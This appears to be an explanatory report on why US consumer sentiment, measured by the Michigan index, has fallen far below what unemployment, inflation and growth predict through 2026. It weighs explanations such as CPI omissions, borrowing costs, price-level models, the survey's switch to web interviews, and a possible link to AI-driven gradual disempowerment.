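# When economic statistics and public sentiment diverge as AI changes the economy

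## What economic statistics and sentiment surveys measure, and the gap between them

Economic statistics add up what people and firms produce, earn, spend and charge, while sentiment surveys ask people how the economy looks to them. In the United States the two moved together for decades, closely enough that economists could estimate the public's mood from a few official figures. Since the pandemic, Americans have rated their economy far lower than growth, unemployment and inflation would predict. In May 2026 the best-known survey, run by the University of Michigan, gave the lowest reading in its history. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes*, credits the writer Kyla Scanlon with coining "vibecession" in 2022 for a period when people feel a recession that the data do not show.

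The gap between economic statistics and public sentiment has grown while companies invest heavily in artificial intelligence. Some people wonder whether it is a warning that the gains from AI are reaching few households, or that the economy is beginning to need people less. How well the gap supports either interpretation depends a good deal on what the statistics and surveys measure.

### What goes into GDP, the CPI and productivity

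Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Statisticians can calculate it in three ways. Suppose a forester sells timber to a workshop for $40, the workshop sells a chair to a shop for $150, and the shop sells the chair to a customer for $200. The output method adds up the value that each business added: $40 + $110 + $50 = $200. The spending method counts only the customer's $200, because including the earlier sales would count them twice. The income method adds up the wages, profits, rents, interest, production taxes and wear on machines that the added value covered in the three businesses, which also total $200.

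A country's GDP can be calculated from spending by adding household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. Adding up incomes instead gives gross domestic income (GDI). The two should be equal, but in practice they differ a little because the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles both, uses sales records for GDP and largely payroll and tax records for GDI. "Real" GDP is GDP with price changes removed.

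Simon Kuznets drew up the first official estimates of American national income in 1934 to find out how far the Depression had reduced it. Wartime planners later used the national accounts to work out how much the country could produce for the military. Kuznets warned from the start that nobody could infer a nation's welfare from such a total. The warning applies to GDP, which does not show who receives the income and counts a dollar spent on a data centre the same as a dollar spent on groceries.

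The consumer price index (CPI) measures changes in the cost of a typical household's purchases. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for October, staff collect prices in 75 urban areas, from about 6,000 homes and 22,000 shops and service businesses, and weight each item's price change by its share of household spending. In autumn 2026 shelter had 35% of the weight, food 13% and gasoline 4%. Most of the shelter weight comes from an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The main version of the index covers more than 90% of the population but leaves out farm families, rural households far from any city, the armed forces and people in prisons or mental hospitals.

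An item's weight in the basket affects how much a price rise that everyone notices moves the whole index. Gasoline rose 37.4% in the year to October 2026, but it made up only about 3% of the basket at the start of that year, so it lifted the index by a little over 1%. The inflation rate is the change in the index over twelve months, so when the rate falls but stays above zero, prices are still rising, only more slowly. A basket that cost $100 in the early 1980s cost $337.51 in October 2026.

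The Bureau began the CPI during the First World War, when shipyards needed a basis for adjusting wages to living costs, and many union contracts and pension plans still rely on it for that purpose. It was never meant to capture every cost a household feels. For example, it excludes interest on loans.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for the business sector by dividing real output, taken from the GDP accounts, by hours worked. If output rises 3% and hours rise 1%, productivity rises about 2%. If statisticians overstate inflation by one percentage point, they understate the growth of real output, and so of productivity, by about one point. Economists use productivity to judge how fast an economy can raise its living standards over the long run, but it doesn't measure whether pay is rising too.

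### The Michigan index

The psychologist George Katona founded the Michigan surveys in 1946, and the University of Michigan's *Survey Description* puts their purpose in terms of spending and saving: households' decisions help to determine where the economy goes, so it pays to know what they have in mind. According to the University of Michigan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the staff draw a random sample of postal addresses in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. Between 900 and 1,000 people take part each month. The Index of Consumer Sentiment, or Michigan index, comes from their answers to five questions, which ask in substance:

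1. Is your household better or worse off financially than it was a year ago?
2. Do you expect it to be better off, worse off or about the same a year from now?
3. Will business conditions in the whole country bring good or bad times financially over the next twelve months?
4. Are the next five years more likely to bring continuous good times, or widespread unemployment or depression?
5. Is this a good or a bad time to buy big household items such as furniture or a refrigerator?

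The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* defines the score for each question as the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, plus 100. The index is the sum of the five scores divided by 6.7558, a figure based on the 1966 total, plus 2.0 to correct for an old change in the sample. If favourable and unfavourable answers balance on every question, each score is 100, the sum is 500, and the index is 76. The index can range from 2 to 150.

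The index averaged 96 in 2019, which means favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 27 percentage points on the average question. In May 2026 the index was 44.8, which means unfavourable answers outnumbered favourable ones by about 42 points.

Three of the five questions ask for a forecast, and two of those concern the country, which most people know mainly through the news. None mentions prices, wages, jobs lost to technology or how much say people feel they have. A fall in the index can reflect any of these, but the index alone can't show which are responsible.

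### The gap as a residual

To say that sentiment is "too low" one needs a figure for what it ought to be. Economists get that figure from a regression, a formula fitted to past data:

predicted sentiment = a + b × (unemployment) + c × (inflation) + …

Researchers choose the values of a, b and c that bring the formula's predictions closest to the sentiment people reported over some period, then put in later values of unemployment, inflation and other variables to predict later sentiment. The sentiment gap, which statisticians call a residual, is reported sentiment minus predicted sentiment. It depends on the years researchers use to fit the formula and the variables they include, so a gap in one model may be absent from another.

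The simplest model of sentiment uses one variable, the misery index, which is the unemployment rate plus the inflation rate. Krugman found that the index predicted sentiment fairly well before Covid, but that since 2022 Americans have felt much worse than it implies.

The calculation is easy to do. Take annual averages of unemployment, inflation and the Michigan index for the fifteen years from 2005 to 2019 and fit a straight line. It comes out at roughly

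predicted sentiment = 123 − 4.9 × (misery index)

and it accounts for about 74% of the variation in sentiment over those years. Now try December 2025. Unemployment was 4.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and inflation was 2.7%, according to the same agency's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for that month. The misery index was therefore 7.1, and the line predicts sentiment of about 88. The Michigan index stood at 52.9, so the gap was −35 points.

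The line's largest errors between 2005 and 2019 were about 13 points, in 2008 and 2009, when the financial system was close to collapse. The result also doesn't depend on the line's exact slope. In 2014 the misery index was 7.8 and sentiment averaged 84, based on the quarterly figures in the University of Michigan's *The Index of Consumer Sentiment*. In November 2026 the misery index was about 7.7 and sentiment was 51.5.

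The misery index is a crude measure. It gives equal weight to a point of inflation and a point of unemployment, and it leaves out wages, wealth and interest rates.

### The Brookings model

Brookings, a Washington think tank, built a fuller model from unemployment, inflation, total consumption and the stock market, using data to September 2024. These four inputs explain 77.4% of the variation in sentiment over 2005–2019, only slightly more than the misery line explains on annual data. After 2019 the relationship breaks down. By September 2024 real GDP had grown 3.0% over four quarters and unemployment was 4.1%. Americans had usually felt good about the economy in such conditions, but sentiment was at 70.1, with bad answers outnumbering good ones.

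The model was fitted to fifteen years of data that include a severe recession and a long recovery but no sustained high inflation. Its estimate of the effect of 9% inflation is therefore extrapolated from much lower rates, which gives some reason to distrust it for 2022. But the prediction error remained in 2024, when inflation was back within the range of the earlier data.

Brookings attributes 8.8 points of the miss to the lingering effect of past inflation, using an estimate by the economists Ryan Cummings and Neale Mahoney that the effect of an inflation shock on sentiment fades by about half each year. It attributes another 3.6 points to party loyalty. When a Democrat is president, Republicans rate the economy about 15 points lower than the data warrant, while Democrats rate it only about 6 points higher. If each party makes up 40% of respondents, the net effect is 0.4 × 6 − 0.4 × 15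 = −3.6. The rest has no measured cause, but Brookings suggests a mixture of negative news coverage, unhappiness about other matters affecting answers about the economy, and an ageing population.

Later events don't fit this account well. If the inflation effect halves every year, the 8.8 points of September 2024 should have shrunk to about 2 by September 2026, though new inflation will have added something. The party effect should have changed sign once a Republican took office in January 2025, lifting the index by a few points. Instead the index fell from 71.7 that month to 52.2 in April and had not recovered by the end of 2026. So the two parts Brookings could measure should have shrunk or reversed, yet the total gap has grown.

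Krugman reports that other analysts can make most of the gap disappear by adding the level of prices, as distinct from their rate of change, to the formula. He is not fully convinced. Prices jumped and sentiment fell after 2020, but much else changed then too, so the added variable may only be separating the years after 2020 from those before.

People's spending also fits badly with their survey answers. Brookings found that real consumption had grown 3.4% a year since January 2021, compared with 2.4% in the 2010s. Economists at the Chicago Fed measured the correlation between sentiment and consumption growth over rolling ten-year periods, using data to March 2026. For the Conference Board's Consumer Confidence Index, a rival to the Michigan survey, the correlation averaged 0.60 before 2020, fell below 0.25 that year and has since risen slowly to around 0.35. It weakened at about the time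 the gap opened in the Michigan index.

### The record from 2022 to December 2026

The table applies the misery line to a few dates. The predictions are rough, so a difference of two or three points between rows is not meaningful.

| Date | Michigan index | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (average) | 96.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 96 | 0 |
| June 2022 | 50.0 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 61 | −11 |
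| March 2024 | 79.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 87 | −8 |
| September 2024 | 70.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 91 | −21 |
| December 2025 | 52.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 88 | −35 |
| May 2026 | 44.8 | 4.3 (March) | 4.2 | 81 | −37 |
| November 2026 | 51.5 | 4.0 | about 3.7 | 85 | −34 |

The first vibecession reached its low in June 2022, when sentiment fell 14.4% in a month to what was then a record low. The University of Michigan's *Inflationary concerns outweigh expected income growth* (2022) compared it to the trough of the 1980 recession. Jobs were plentiful, but prices were rising 9.1% a year, and the first official estimates showed GDP shrinking slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The misery line predicts most of that low. Inflation then fell by more than half, and sentiment recovered to 79.4 in March 2024. More surprisingly, sentiment then fell again while the official figures stayed good. Some of the drop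 during 2024 may come from the survey's move from telephone to web interviews between April and July of that year.

The obvious trigger for the 2026 low was the conflict with Iran. Supply disruptions in the Strait of Hormuz raised gasoline prices by more than 50%, and in May 57% of respondents mentioned high prices unprompted as a drain on their finances, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (2026). The index fell from 49.8 to 44.8, the lowest since data collection began in 1952, according to Dawn's *US consumer confidence fell even further than estimated in May* (2026). Inflation in the year to May was 4.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for that month. That is high by recent standards but less than half the rate of June 2022, when sentiment was five points higher.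 Growth does not explain the low either. Krugman, writing that spring, called growth sluggish but thought the economy was nowhere near bad enough to justify the worst sentiment on record.

Sentiment rebounded to 55.2 in July and fell to 48.1 in September, according to the monthly series on Equibles' *University of Michigan* page. It then rose 3.5 points from October to a final 51.5 in November, as trend.at's *Michigan-Konsumklima steigt auf 51,5 Punkte* (2026) reported. It rose again to 55.7 in December's preliminary reading, according to the Reuters story in KSEV Radio's *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). Neither rise reaches the 4.8 points that Michigan requires to treat a monthly change as statistically significant. Preliminary readings can also be revised substantially. May's was 48.2, and the final figure was more than three points lower.

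The economist Menzie Chinn notes in *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (Econbrowser, 2026) that December's sentiment level is still low even after adjusting for the switch to web interviews. Chinn also finds that Republicans' expectations have moved in the opposite direction to those of Democrats and independents since the November elections, so part of the improvement may be political.

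Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month while unemployment fell to 4.0%. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and about 178,000 people left the labour force that month. The fall in unemployment still counts as an improvement in the misery index. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year and prices about 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. Neither the misery index nor the four Brookings inputs would directly capture that loss. The inflation figure is approximate because the government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting that October's prices. The bureau therefore could not publish a twelve-month rate for October 2026, and November's figures were due on 10 December.

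The 2026 gap is real by any simple measure and much larger than the one that gave the vibecession its name, but its cause is less clear. Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan surveys, said in the Washington Examiner's *'Vibepression'* (2026) that many economic relationships "kind of broke" during the pandemic, and pointed to falling trust in institutions and to social media feeds as possible influences. In the same article, Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute for International Economics suspects that AI contributes to the gap, because enthusiasm for it raises share prices while people who own no shares may see AI mostly as a threat to their jobs.

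### What the gap might warn of

Researchers who study the risks of AI use the term gradual disempowerment for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without a sudden catastrophe or a hostile AI. People's influence over an economy rests largely on firms needing their labour and spending. If firms come to need both less, output could keep growing while people have less say in what it is used for. The loss may be relative, with people living comfortably but holding a shrinking share of economic influence, or absolute, with people struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy. A gap between measured growth and how people feel they are doing is at least something one would expect to see on the way to absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment might produce no such gap, since comfortable people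 may have little to complain about.

Whether the gap can serve as a warning depends largely on what it contains. A useful warning appears when a danger is present and not otherwise, but the gap is a residual, so it reflects everything its model omits. There are five views of what accounts for the gap, and more than one may be right.

One explanation for the gap is that people are reacting to costs the price index leaves out, so official figures overstate how well off they are. Another is that the way people answer surveys has changed more than the economy has. Some economists accept that both the growth and the pessimism are real, and argue that the growth reaches too few people. Others think official statistics miss much of the value people get from AI, especially when it is free or cheap, which would make the low mood harder to explain. The most alarming view is that growth disconnected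 from people's lives is an early sign of disempowerment.

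## The view that people feel costs the price index leaves out

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people are right about what their lives cost. One version of this view is that the CPI leaves out expenses that households pay, above all interest on loans, which would mean that official figures overstate how well off people are. The other is that the CPI is sound, but economists use it to measure price changes over twelve months, while shoppers compare today's prices with the ones they remember. In that case, the official figures may be fine, and people may still be angry about the price rises of 2022.

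### What the CPI counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the cost of shelter through rents. Rents that tenants pay make up 7.5% of the spending in the consumer price index (CPI), according to *Homeownership and the Cost of Living* (Chodorow-Reich, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026). Owners' equivalent rent, the estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, makes up another 25.1%. House prices and mortgage rates affect the CPI only if they affect rents.

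The first national price index from the BLS, published in 1921, counted rents but left out the costs of owning a home, partly because it covered workers on modest pay, who seldom owned one. In 1953 the BLS brought in better-off households and added house prices, mortgage interest, property taxes and insurance. It replaced these with owners' equivalent rent in 1983. Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer (2024) point out in *The True Cost of Living* that the BLS also removed interest on car loans in 1998.

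The 1983 change was made because a house is partly an investment. The National Academies' *Modernizing the Consumer Price Index for the 21st Century* (2022) gives the example of a family that buys a house for $300,000 and lives there for ten years. The family's housing cost is clearly not $300,000 in the first year and nothing afterwards. The family uses the house as a place to live each month, and rent is the closest thing to a market price for that.

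The old method came close to making the mistake in the example. A U.S. Treasury paper explains that it counted the full price of homes people had just bought, plus the interest due over half the term of the mortgage, with no discount for payments far in the future. For 1979 it showed housing inflation 5.7 percentage points higher than a later BLS series that recalculates the period, mostly by using rents. But in Full Stack Economics' *Why the government took home prices out of its main inflation index*, the economist Jonathan Hazell, who has compared the two methods, says the old one made inflation more volatile but no higher or lower on average.

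For somebody buying a house, though, the omission is large. The monthly payment on a fixed-rate loan over 30 years is

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−360)

where r is a twelfth of the annual interest rate. A loan of $320,000 costs about $1,349 a month at 3%, roughly the rate in 2021, and $2,129 at 7%. The buyer pays $780 more each month, a rise of 58%, for the same house at the same price. If rents stay where they are, the CPI records nothing. Under the pre-1983 method the BLS would have counted fifteen years of interest on this loan in the month of purchase, about $118,000 at 3% and $300,000 at 7%. Meanwhile a neighbour who borrowed at 3% in 2021 still pays $1,349.

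Another choice is to weight prices by total spending, which makes households that spend more count for more. Suppose one household spends $30,000 a year, a fifth of it on food, and another spends $120,000, a tenth of it on food. Together they spend 12% of their money on food. If food prices rise 10% and other prices stay the same, the index for the pair rises 1.2%, but the lower-spending household's costs rise 2%.

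Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that costs rose 4.1% for low-income households in the year to September 2026 and 3.7% for high-income ones. On the misery line fitted to American data, that 0.4-point difference in inflation lowers predicted sentiment by only about 2 points.

Statisticians also adjust prices for changes in quality. If a carmaker adds a safety camera and raises the price from $30,000 to $31,500, and statisticians value the camera at $1,000, the index records a rise of $500, or 1.7%. A buyer who never wanted the camera, and can no longer get the car without it, pays 5% more. But the index can also be too high when statisticians miss improvements. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the CPI in 1996, thought the index overstated the rise in rents because statisticians neglected improvements in apartments.

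News reports also tend to give the index as a yearly rate of change. If a basket costs $100 one year, $109 the next and $112 the year after, inflation falls from 9% to under 3%, which is reported as good news. But the shopper is still paying 12% more than two years earlier.

### The cost of borrowing

Households' interest payments grew by about 30% in 2023, the fastest rise on record. In *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living* (2024), Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues, including former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, argued that models of sentiment had been missing this increase.

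They first fitted an ordinary model, which predicts the Michigan index from official inflation, unemployment and stock market growth, to data from 1978 to 2019. In 2023 sentiment averaged 2.1 standard deviations below the model's prediction. (A standard deviation measures how far a series typically strays from its average.) Then they replaced official inflation with their own index. They estimated how the CPI's homeownership component had responded to house prices and mortgage rates before 1983, and used that relationship to work out what the component would have been since then. They also added interest on car loans, credit cards and other personal borrowing, with a weight of 2.5%.

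With the new index in the model, the gap at the end of 2023 shrank by more than 70%, to 0.6 standard deviations. Adding grocery and gasoline prices to the original model made almost no difference, which counts against the view that those prices caused the gap.

Their other evidence comes from Michigan's secondary questions. Worries about income were about as low in 2023 as in 2019, so jobs don't explain the low sentiment. Worries about the cost of living were higher than official inflation could explain, and the unexplained part moved with borrowing costs. In November 2023, 68% of respondents called it a bad time to buy a house because of high interest rates, the largest share since 1982. *Borrowing costs weakened consumer sentiment in 2023* (Ansell, 2024) reports that the group also studied ten rich countries from 1973 to 2023 and found low sentiment strongly correlated with rising interest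 rates. Recent gaps were large in Germany, Austria and Spain as well as the United States, and small in Britain and France, which counts against explanations that depend on American politics.

The weak point of this view is the index itself, which shows inflation peaking at 18% in 2022, against 9% officially, and still at 8% at the end of 2023. The economist J. W. Mason (2025), in *The Cost of Living and the Cost of Money*, thinks it overstates inflation because it revives the practice of counting years of future interest at once. Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer themselves say the BLS had good reasons to remove interest rates from the official index and should not restore them. Mason instead added the interest that households were paying, which rose from $600 billion a year at the end of 2020 to over $1 trillion at the end of 2023. On this measure, inflation was up to two points higher than the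 official rate in 2021–22 and about half a point higher in 2024. On the misery line, half a point of inflation corresponds to about 2.5 points of sentiment, and the gap in September 2024 was 21 points.

The gap in Britain is of a similar size. The ONS index of household costs, which includes mortgage interest, rose 3.6% in the year to December 2025, while the CPI rose 3.4%.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues surveyed people about how much wealth they would give up to own a home instead of renting, and used the answers in a model of when households buy, rent and move. In the model, a permanent two-point rise in mortgage rates raises the cost of shelter by 2.6%, compared with zero in an index based on rents. A cruder measure, which assumes every owner immediately pays the new rate, gives 40%. Since shelter is about a third of the CPI, a 2.6% rise would add a little under one point to the whole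 index.

Over 2019–2024, however, their index rose about as much as rents. Unexpected inflation reduced the real value of existing owners' mortgages, which offset much of what higher rates cost new buyers. So a careful measure of housing costs gives little support to the idea that the CPI badly understated what the average household paid. People may still have felt shut out of buying a home. Far more of them told the Michigan survey that it was a bad time to buy a house than would have bought one that year anyway.

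The larger problem is timing. According to Bolhuis and colleagues, sentiment depends on how fast borrowing costs are growing, not how high they are. That fits early 2024 well, when rates stopped climbing and sentiment recovered. But the gap on the misery line then grew from 8 points in March 2024 to 35 in December 2025, and mortgage rates have not risen since early 2024 by anything comparable to their earlier jump from under 3% to over 7%. Borrowing costs plausibly explain part of the 2023 gap, but probably not most of the present one.

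### Why people mind price rises

If pay keeps up with prices, a higher price level makes nobody poorer, so it is not obvious why people would resent it for years. For *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (2024), the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva ran two surveys of representative samples of Americans, taking up a question that the economist Robert Shiller had asked in 1997.

The main answer, as with Shiller, was that people think inflation makes them poorer. According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, 80% of respondents believed that prices systematically rise faster than wages. Those who had received a raise tended to credit their own performance or career progress, not inflation. This helps explain how people can feel cheated when they are no worse off. If prices and pay both rise 20%, a worker can buy as much as before but feels that higher prices have taken away a raise they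 earned.

Many respondents also thought firms could raise pay but chose not to in order to protect profits. Few connected inflation with anything good, such as lower unemployment. They blamed government and business for it, though attitudes differed by party and income. Lower-income people in particular reported costly changes to their budgets, and Stantcheva found that inflation also caused stress.

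Other surveys suggest that these beliefs are fairly widespread. In *Low Passthrough from Inflation Expectations to Income Growth Expectations*, Hajdini, Knotek and colleagues (2023) found that when consumers expect 5 more points of inflation, they expect only about 1 more point of income growth. People also do not notice prices in proportion to what they spend. In *Does Experiencing High Inflation Change Economic Behavior?*, Hertzberg, Li and Paulson (2026) cite research showing that how often people buy something affects their inflation expectations more than its share of their budget. The CPI weights items by their share of spending, so it can give car insurance more weight than eggs even when eggs matter more to the public's idea of inflation.

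The reasons people give in surveys don't prove what caused their views, and Stantcheva's respondents had recently lived through a period when prices did rise faster than pay. But the surveys suggest why high prices might keep hurting people after inflation has fallen, as the second version of this view holds.

### Morris's excess-prices model

The data journalist G. Elliott Morris built that idea into a forecasting model in April 2026. *It's the prices, stupid* (Morris, 2026) starts with a conventional model based on unemployment, CPI inflation and the stock market, which missed the Michigan index by an average of 20 points a month after 2020. Replacing the CPI with core PCE, a price index favoured by the Federal Reserve that leaves out food and energy, roughly halved the error.

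Morris then added news coverage, which helped less, and a measure of how far prices stood above their pre-pandemic trend. The average error fell to 5.8 points. An alternative variable, the share of people who said in the Michigan survey that higher prices had hurt their finances, lowered the error to 4.7 points. That result is weaker than it looks because it uses answers to one survey question to predict answers to others in the same survey.

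The second version, by Morris, in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, concentrates on the price level and works like this:

1. Make a basket of everyday essentials: 25% food, 50% shelter and 25% vehicles.
2. For any given month, fit a straight line to the basket's price from fifteen years earlier to five years earlier, and extend the line to the present. This is what the basket "should" cost.
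3. Take the percentage by which the actual price exceeds that figure. These are the excess prices.
4. Divide by average inflation over the previous ten years.

The five-year gap in step 2 keeps the recent surge out of the trend. For April 2026, the trend uses prices from 2011 to 2021, nearly all from before the surge. Step 4 allows for people getting used to inflation. In Morris's example, an excess of 15% after a decade of 6% inflation scores 2.5, while an excess of 10% after a decade of 2% inflation scores 5. In support, Morris cites the political scientists Derek Epp and Christopher Wlezien, who found that an economic shock of the same size lowers sentiment by 13 points after good times and 8 after bad times.

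Morris tested the model on two periods it had not been fitted to, 1972 to 1983 and after 2020. For the later test, the model used only data up to 2016. The errors below are root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared monthly miss), in points of the Michigan index.

| Test period | Conventional model | With excess prices added |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s and early 1980s | 9.7 | 9.6 |
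| 2020s | 21.4 | 8.7 |

Morris reads this as evidence that the relationship holds under very different kinds of inflation. The 2020s row is impressive, but the 1970s row shows something more modest, because the conventional model did just as well for that decade without excess prices. Morris notes that even this result depends on the division in step 4, without which the model would have predicted a collapse in sentiment throughout the 1970s.

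The model predicts sentiment almost exactly for 2024 and to within 7 points for 2022 and 2023, but its predictions are too high by about 11 points for 2025 and 12 points for 2026. Step 4 may be part of the reason. As the years of high inflation enter the ten-year average, the same excess counts for less, so the model predicts that people will mind it less, but they seem to mind it more.

### A price shock after a long calm

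Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Daniel Posthumus independently reached a similar result in *The way we were* (2026), a paper from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Their starting model has the same four inputs as the Brookings model and also predicts much too high a level of sentiment after 2019.

They first tried to fix the misery index by adding unemployment to the change in prices over four years instead of one. The revised index stayed high while people stayed gloomy, as it should. But it rose in 2023–24, when sentiment was improving, and fell sharply afterward, when sentiment was worsening.

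So they tried the price level. They extended the average growth of prices from 2014 to 2019 to the present and measured how far actual prices stood above that trend. With this variable in the model, the gap closes completely, and sentiment in 2024–25 is even slightly better than predicted. The result depends on the survey, though. For the Conference Board's index, where the gap was already smaller, the same variable overshoots, and Americans appear more cheerful than the model predicts.

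The method failed when Bernstein and Posthumus applied it to the inflation of 1979–80. The conventional model already tracked sentiment closely, leaving no gap to explain, and adding the price variable made the predictions slightly worse. Morris's figures for the 1970s show nearly the same result, though Morris presents them as a success. In both analyses, the price level explains a great deal about sentiment in the 2020s but adds nothing for the earlier inflation.

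Bernstein and Posthumus suggest that the difference comes from people's past experience of inflation. Someone who was 18 when inflation peaked in 1974 was only 23 in 1979 and had lived with rising prices for years. By 2022, nobody under 43 had been alive the last time inflation passed 7.5%. They also point to pay. In the four years before the pandemic, grocery prices barely rose and wages grew much faster. In the four years after, wages rose only slightly faster than grocery prices, and electricity prices rose nearly twice as fast as wages. People remember when a paycheck bought more groceries, even if the loss since then has been small.

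### Krugman's objections

Krugman, who had seen a draft of that paper, raised three objections to the price-level explanation in April 2026. One, already mentioned, is that with only one episode as evidence, the price variable may just be a stand-in for the time period.

Bernstein largely concedes this in a reply the same day, *Links to One Paper and One Speech*, saying that almost anything that jumped at the time would improve the fit, including Covid cases, ships stuck in ports and hours worked from home. The price level does better than those because it jumped and stayed up, but that isn't evidence that people care about it. Morris has a better answer, which is that models fitted to 2004–2026 and then applied to the late 1990s also do better with a price-level variable. Without that variable, the models put sentiment in those years 11 to 15 points too low, and adding it removes most of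 the error. This is some evidence from a second period, although the models' estimates still depend partly on data from the 2020s.

Krugman's next question was why the effect has no expiry date. The surge began five years earlier, few people can recall what groceries cost in April 2021, and sentiment was getting worse. Morris and Nir (2026), in *It'll be years before Americans get used to higher prices*, replied that five years is too soon. By their estimate prices were about 15% above what consumers had come to expect. They calculated when the excess would disappear under different rates of future inflation:

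| Inflation from 2026 onwards | Source of the rate | Excess reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Federal Reserve's target | April 2029 |
| 2.7% | Bond prices | August 2029 |
| 3.0% | Federal Reserve's consumer survey | November 2029 |
| 3.5% | Michigan survey, next five years | April 2030 |
| 4.7% | Michigan survey, next year | After 2040 |

Inflation was about 3.7% in autumn 2026, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for now. The table's dates depend on the five-year gap in Morris's trend, however, and nobody has measured how long people remember prices. With 2% inflation, the excess turns negative after 2029 as the surge becomes part of the trend, and the model would then predict unusually high sentiment in the early 2030s. Bernstein and Posthumus have the opposite problem, because their trend line keeps its pre-pandemic slope and the shock never fades unless prices grow more slowly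 than they did before 2020. Bernstein argues in *Is the Affordability Crisis a Crisis?* that people will get used to the new prices as long as pay grows faster than prices, but that new shocks such as tariffs interrupt the process. That could account for the worsening since 2025, though it also makes the theory harder to refute.

The last objection is that Ronald Reagan got credit for falling inflation and Biden did not. Consumer prices rose by about 21% both in Reagan's first term and under Biden, and in both cases inflation fell while prices kept rising. Yet Reagan won re-election on the slogan "Morning in America".

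The reply is that inflation had been low for a long time before it rose under Biden. Average inflation over the previous ten years was about 7% in late 1984 and 3% in late 2024, so by Morris's measure the same excess would score more than twice as high in 2024 as in 1984. The hypothesis is reasonable, and Krugman grants that it may be right. But it rests on comparing two periods of inflation forty years apart, and the researchers proposed it after they knew how both had turned out. Krugman also thinks it doesn't explain the past year. He guesses that people are angry because they were lied to, since Donald Trump promised in 2024 to bring down grocery prices on his first day in office and to halve energy bills, and neither happened.

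### How much of the gap closes

The gap shrinks every time researchers change the price measure. Using core PCE removes about half of it, counting borrowing costs by the old method removes over 70% of it for 2023, and including the price level removes nearly all of it for 2022 to 2024. These effects must overlap, because they add up to far more than the whole gap. Interest rates, the price level and much else rose within about two years of each other, and a few years of monthly data cannot separate their effects. There is good evidence that prices in some form account for most of the gap up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about which prices matter or why people minded them.

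One version of the view, that the CPI leaves out a large real cost, is only partly right. It holds for recent and would-be house buyers, but the more careful estimates put the effect for the average household at about one percentage point of inflation, too little to produce a gap of this size. The other version, that people react to the price level, fits the data much better, but it requires no error in the CPI. Morris's basket and the Stanford trend line are both built from official price data. The gap opened before AI had much effect on anyone's income. If people's reaction to the price level explains most of it, the gap reflects a shock to their expectations more than hidden poverty, and it should fade by about 2030 if inflation settles down, whatever happens with AI.

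Prices explain the gap least well in the most recent period, when spending on AI was growing fastest. Morris's model leaves 11 or 12 points unexplained in 2025 and 2026. Morris guesses that tariffs and other shocks under Trump are responsible, and that news and social media may have contributed somewhat.

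## The view that the surveys changed more than the economy did

The price models explain sentiment least well in 2025 and 2026, and every reading from those years comes from a survey that the University of Michigan had recently changed. Its interviewers phoned people until March 2024, and since July 2024 respondents have answered on the web. If people give gloomier answers online than to an interviewer, the index will drop even if their mood hasn't changed. Some economists think this explains a good part of the gap. Others point to people who judge the economy by which party holds the White House, or to news and social media that make the country look worse than people's own lives.

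### From telephone to web

Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, reported that one completed telephone interview had come to take more than 90 calls and over three hours of an interviewer's time. Michigan therefore stopped calling random mobile numbers and began sampling postal addresses and interviewing people online. It phased in the web interviews to avoid a sharp break in any single month, raising their share of the sample from 25% in April 2024 to 50% in May, 75% in June and 100% from July.

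Michigan had run a web version of the survey alongside the telephone one since 2017, and their indexes had a correlation of 0.97. Michigan cites this as evidence that both methods capture the same information. The correlation shows that the indexes rise and fall together, but not that they are at the same level. If every web reading were exactly ten points below the telephone reading, the correlation would still be 1.

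Web readings do tend to be lower, most consistently on questions about current conditions. Hsu thinks the likely reason is that Michigan trains its interviewers to sound friendly, which probably draws out more favourable answers.

To measure the effect of Michigan's switch to online interviews, the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi used a Morning Consult survey that asks the same questions and has always been online. They estimated that the switch was lowering the Michigan index by 8.9 points, or more than 11%, according to Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024). They also found that people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 25 to be in the online group during the transition. Older people report lower sentiment, but age doesn't explain the drop because the estimate adjusts for differences between the groups. Michigan's own analysis put the difference at 6.6 points,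 according to Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024).

Michigan nevertheless publishes the index without a correction. In the University of Michigan's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024), Hsu argues that the effect differs from question to question, that no single adjustment would suit all users, and that researchers can make their own from the published data. A simple correction would have a precedent, though, since the index formula already adds 2.0 points to account for an old change in the sample.

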